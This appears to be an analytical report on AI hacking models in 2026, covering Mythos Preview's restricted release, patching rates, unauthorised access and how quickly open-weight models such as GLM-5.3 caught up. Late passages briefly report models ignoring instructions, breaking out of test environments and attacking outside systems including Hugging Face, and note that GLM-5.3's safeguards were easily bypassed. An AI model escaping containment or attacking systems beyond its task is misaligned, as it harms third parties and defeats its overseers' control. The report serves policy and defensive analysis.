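Mozilla had the clearest success. It fixed its 271 Firefox flaws in a single release. It had found fewer than a tenth as many with Claude Opus 4.6 for an earlier release. Mozilla employs the programmers who write the patches, and most copies of Firefox update themselves, so a fix can reach users within days. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

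Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Cloudflare runs these systems itself, so it doesn't have to persuade customers to install fixes. But the published figures don't show how quickly it fixed the bugs.

Axios reported that Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. The company said the models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Like Cloudflare, it used the models' ability to combine minor flaws to decide which ones to fix. But many of its products run on customers' own networks, and its rapid work gives those customers little protection until they install the patches.

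Epoch AI looked for the same effect across 21 large organisations by counting the high- and critical-severity flaws they published. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and the jump in spending on searches, so it can't show how much the model contributed.

The April figure probably includes some work that began before the launch, since fixing and publishing a flaw usually takes weeks. Epoch's count is still encouraging. Large software makers generally publish a flaw when its patch is ready, so the count suggests that these organisations were fixing many more serious flaws than in 2025, whichever model found them. It doesn't measure how many customers had installed the patches.

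The gap between companies and volunteers was still wide in late November, when Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports. An "issue" may be much less serious than a vulnerability, so the number isn't directly comparable to the 629 patches in open-source projects. But Anthropic could assign its own staff to the work, which it couldn't do with volunteer maintainers.

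### Recorded and exploited flaws

More than 100,000 flaws had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them using AI, according to Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. Project Glasswing directly accounts for little of this, since VulnCheck's 442 entries for Anthropic are about 0.5% of the year's total. Many other people were also searching with AI.

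Most of these flaws probably existed before 2026, and recording them is part of getting rid of them, so the software had not become twice as dangerous. According to the tracking site Zero Day Clock, the count rose partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck found attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, or 1,363, and that this share had stayed stable. The same share of twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited flaws. Other counts show a smaller increase. CISA's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks grew 37% faster than a year earlier, while recorded flaws rose 105%, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

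These catalogues use different rules, but each recorded more exploited flaws than the year before. The counts don't show how much harm attackers did, because one flaw may affect a single company or thousands, or whether attackers used AI. The 1.4% is provisional, since attackers have had little time to use the flaws published in the autumn and some attacks go unnoticed. Zero Day Clock does not calculate the percentage of recorded flaws that were exploited, because the change in who can issue CVE numbers affects only the number recorded.

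The rate was even lower for flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that early access worked, because defenders found and patched the flaws before attackers knew about them. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing which of the flaws attackers would have found and used if Anthropic had not reported them.

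In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered flaws, and one of its researchers concluded that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That conclusion was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it came before the PHP attacks in October.

### Microsoft's record month

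Microsoft shows how much a rich company can speed up its repairs. On 13 October it released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws, as Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Its record for a full year before 2026 was 1,261, in 2020. Before June it had averaged about 100 fixes a month, according to Cisco Talos security researchers cited by Hinton. Microsoft credited language models with finding so many flaws.

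Only one of October's flaws was already under attack when Microsoft released the fixes. Microsoft apparently patched the others before any attack it knew of, which is the purpose of a head start. But the total doesn't show how many flaws remained unfixed. If Microsoft was finding 2,000 a month, its backlog was growing even in a record month.

The fixes also meant more work for Microsoft's customers. Krebs reports that security experts worry about the strain on the teams that have to test so many updates. Few of the flaws are urgent. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra pointed out that CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities so far in 2026, and advised starting with those. Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws by then.

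Cisco Talos expects the flood to subside once AI has worked through the existing code. Until then, organisations have to choose which fixes to install first. Under a CISA directive from June, American federal agencies rank fixes by whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to install the fix and must also check whether someone has already broken in. By contrast, organisations typically take three months to patch exploited vulnerabilities, according to Moody's research reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October.

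## Whether access limits hold, and for how long

Taking three months to install a fix is much less dangerous while attackers lack a model that can find and exploit the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI tried to prolong that period by limiting who could use their models. It can end in several ways, which differ in who gains the ability to hack and whether anyone can take it away again:

- Outsiders use the restricted model without permission, until the developer notices and cuts them off.
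- A rival company builds an equally good model and decides for itself who may use it.
- The developer releases such a model to the public, usually with safeguards.
- Somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model. Anyone can copy it, and nobody can recall the copies.

All of these happened in some form within six months of 7 April 2026.

### The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg's story of 21 April, reported that outsiders from a forum had used Mythos Preview continuously since launch day, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

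In a statement quoted in Jungco's (2026) *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating the reported access but did not confirm that it had occurred. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company also said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

Nobody had publicly named the group when Doyle (2026) wrote *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model* two days after Bloomberg's story. Doyle described many attempts before the group succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with access on the first day. Outsiders had no way to check whether the group had avoided hacking.

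David Lindner, a security chief quoted by Fortune, wasn't surprised that the model had leaked so quickly. The Next Web criticised Anthropic for relying on vendors' systems rather than technical controls to keep people out. The length of the group's access is arguably more embarrassing than the break-in. If the group had been using the model for two weeks and still could, Anthropic had either not noticed or not managed to stop it, even though a small membership was supposed to make supervision easier.

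Supporters of the restriction could answer that access by a handful of curious people is much less dangerous than access by the whole public. Anthropic still controlled the model, so it could investigate and shut the group out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists control over access among the things a developer permanently gives up by publishing a model's files. On this view, the leak was one supplier's security failure and did not end the head start.

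Foreign intelligence services are a harder problem for supporters of access limits than an online forum is, because they have more skill and more reason to keep quiet about their work. The head start may have been short against governments from the beginning.

### How long people expected the head start to last

Before Mythos Preview came out, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability. By that measure, a closed model announced in April 2026 would have an open-weight match between August and December.

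Anthropic cut its estimate from about 18 months in April, which meant October 2027, to between six and twelve months by 2 June. In early May, Dario Amodei estimated that other American companies were one to three months behind and Chinese developers six to twelve.

Opinions differed most about China. Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, said his company would probably have an open-weight rival to Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Two days earlier, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Pukar Hamal, head of the American company SecurityPal AI, thought China lacked the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model.

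### Rival companies

OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview in about three weeks, at least on several tests. By the end of April, GPT-5.5 was on general sale and performed about as well in AISI's tests.

AI models' hacking ability grew faster than AISI had expected. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both April models then exceeded the new trend too, according to Help Net Security. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of faster progress.

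Two companies made similar advances in the same month, so probably neither needed a secret method. Anthropic could keep its own model from the public, but that did not slow well-funded competitors already developing similar models.

A newer version of Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's May tests, and Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on exploits. Axios reported that by late June OpenAI had improved GPT-5.5-Cyber, which then beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Amodei's estimate of one to three months was about right by any of these tests.

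When a rival company catches up, attackers don't directly gain access to unrestricted hacking tools. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with filters and trained refusals, and limited its more permissive versions to people who had passed its identity checks. But defenders now depended on two companies' safeguards, and an attacker needed to get past only one.

### The general release of Claude Fable 5

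Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, on general sale on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. In April Anthropic had argued that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Either its safeguards had since improved a great deal or it had been too pessimistic. It may also have felt pressure from GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy.

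Fable 5 had been out for three days when the American government's ban on foreign users led Anthropic to suspend it for everyone. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, one day after the ban. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, later found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build exploits. The government lifted its ban on 30 June. For more than two weeks, a company checking its own programs could download a Chinese model that would help with exploits but couldn't use Fable 5.

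A general release ends the head start only if attackers can get past the safeguards. Anthropic's researchers later tried some simple ways to bypass the safeguards on Claude models, and none worked. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and a patient attacker would try more than simple methods. Still, a model that refuses most attackers helps them much less than one they can download and alter.

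### AISI's comparison in July

AISI measured how many months open-weight models were behind closed ones. If an open-weight model released in June performs like a closed model released in February, it is four months behind. In July the institute published results for GLM-5.2 and for V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

On 70 short tests of individual hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI independently made the same comparison. But in The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tests and further behind on the network.

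The gap of four to seven months was narrower than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. But the institute warned that the gap could not be used to predict when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, because both had made unusually large jumps.

AISI had less confidence in the network result because it had only a few simulated networks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. It hadn't tuned its setup for the open-weight models, so it thought it had probably underestimated them slightly.

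The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Low prices help an attacker most on tasks that a model completes occasionally, because the attacker can keep trying. They help much less if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in mid-August but at first held back its files. It gave selected partners early access, which Baptista and Chen compared to Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

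Partners were supposed to spend two weeks evaluating the model's safety, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai published the files on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, as noze's *GLM-5.3* reports. That left partners very little time to fix anything they found, and users even less time to install the fixes.

On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could build working exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic had wanted to give defenders a head start against such models, which the paper says "have now arrived".

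In *Open weights, no brakes*, the blogger Jeroen Vonk (2026) reports Anthropic's figures from two tests. In the first, the models had to build complete exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In the second, the models had to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero.

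An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for flaws for a day, with less than an hour of their own work. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A similar kind of attack had made Anthropic cautious about Mythos Preview in April.

The important difference was in the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Vonk estimated that removing them entirely would cost about $1,200, a trivial amount for a ransomware gang.

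Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when people think open-weight ones are dangerous, but outside testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. On 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, the security company Irregular found that it could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Only Anthropic's results compare it closely with Mythos Preview.

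In Irregular's separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. According to traeai, AI companies' models had also broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems that summer, a danger that limits on customer access do not address.

### What counts as a match

The head start had lasted 140 days when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's files, and 175 days when Anthropic published its finding. The earlier date matters more because attackers didn't have to wait for Anthropic's analysis. But other tests would give a different date.

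| Test | Open-weight model | Files available | Days after 7 April | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in selected code | GLM-5.2 | Mid-June | About 70 | Roughly level with Mythos |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July | 111 | 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier Mythos Preview |
| Complete exploits for V8 | GLM-5.3 | 25 August | 140 | 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview |

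The GLM-5.2 result comes from the security company Semgrep and the *Wall Street Journal*, as Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert*. At almost the same time, AISI found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. These findings can both be right, because earlier models were already strong at finding flaws in selected code, while AISI's tasks covered many other skills and its network required a long series of them.

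A single result can give a misleading picture of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model could complete The Last Ones, which no model had done before April, but on average it reached only step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, the V8 test, without building a complete exploit, because the test gives credit for partial progress such as crashing the program. The leading models completed 20 of the 41 exploits on average.

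GLM-5.3 had come close to the Mythos model Anthropic announced in April but remained well behind Mythos 5, released in June. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 did slightly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, 84.5% to 83.8%. But it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 tasks on ExploitGym, compared with 247. ExploitGym's official time limit was six hours, but noze points out that Z.ai adjusted the time for each model's speed.

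Epoch AI's combined score supports a more cautious answer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before the public had heard of Mythos. But on 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that "today's best open-weight model" was six to seven months behind, and counting back from that date gives late March or April. If the gap is counted from August, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview overall by then.

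Building complete exploits is probably the fairest test of this head start, since Cheng and colleagues gave that ability as the main concern behind the limited release. By that standard, Anthropic's April estimate of 18 months was far too long. Amodei's estimate for Chinese developers was closer. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's files about six weeks before 7 October, the six-month mark from the launch. If the count starts on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos, GLM-5.3 took almost exactly six months, but defenders outside the company didn't have Mythos for the first six weeks.

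Whether Tang's forecast holds also depends on the test. By August, GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, but Z.ai still had until the end of December to produce a convincing rival on exploits. Hamal was right that China was still behind, but a developer can catch up with an older model without having the world's best one.

### What the 20 weeks were worth

More than 1,800 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in late August, when a similarly capable model became free to download. Attackers would have to find those flaws themselves, and some were minor, but defenders' head start had not been long enough to fix them all.

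The lead was also shorter for anyone who joined late. The 150 organisations that entered Glasswing on 2 June had 12 weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared. Euro-area banks and the EU's cybersecurity agency, still waiting in July, had even less. Expanding access gradually makes sense when the developer expects an 18-month lead, but much less sense when the lead is under five months.

Defenders with the newest models still have an advantage after one head start ends. They can look for flaws that April's model would miss, while attackers relying on open-weight models remain some months behind. Vetted access can thus give defenders a series of short head starts, but they benefit from each one only if they get every new model promptly and can fix the flaws it finds before the next batch of reports arrives.

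Downloading a model also doesn't make someone a skilled hacker. Sivesind says GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model), which makes it far too large for an ordinary home computer. In June one researcher told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs seen in real attacks weren't very good, and that criminals' skill at using AI lagged behind their ambitions. That was before GLM-5.3 came out. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon said that criminals who had been buying illicit AI tools could now build their own.

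Open-weight models also help defenders, including those Anthropic and OpenAI turned away. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can protect against millions of others. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thought this was overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

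Papadatos's objection resembles the patching problem, since a hospital that can run GLM-5.3 for free still has to wait for its suppliers' patches. Free access is much more useful to volunteer programmers, who can fix the code themselves and may never have qualified for the restricted models.

The serious flaws revealed in October, including those in PHP, led some people to reconsider the risks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described that month as when the dangers of AI hacking started to become real. He was also encouraged by the number of people working to patch software. The October flaws are weak evidence against open-weight models in particular, since Calif built PHP2Shell mainly with a closed model. They do show what a skilled team can do with good AI, and attackers can now download open-weight models with some of the same ability.

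Governments have few ways to control models once anyone can download them. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for checking new models' hacking ability didn't cover open-weight ones. American officials could block Fable 5 within days because Anthropic ran it, but they had no comparable power over copies of GLM-5.3.

The next head start could be shorter. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models in general ability. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Open-weight models have lagged further on hacking than on general ability, so the next head start may last longer than 93 days. But Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in programming and reasoning. If that holds for other developers'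 models, the lag in hacking and the lag in general ability should eventually move together.
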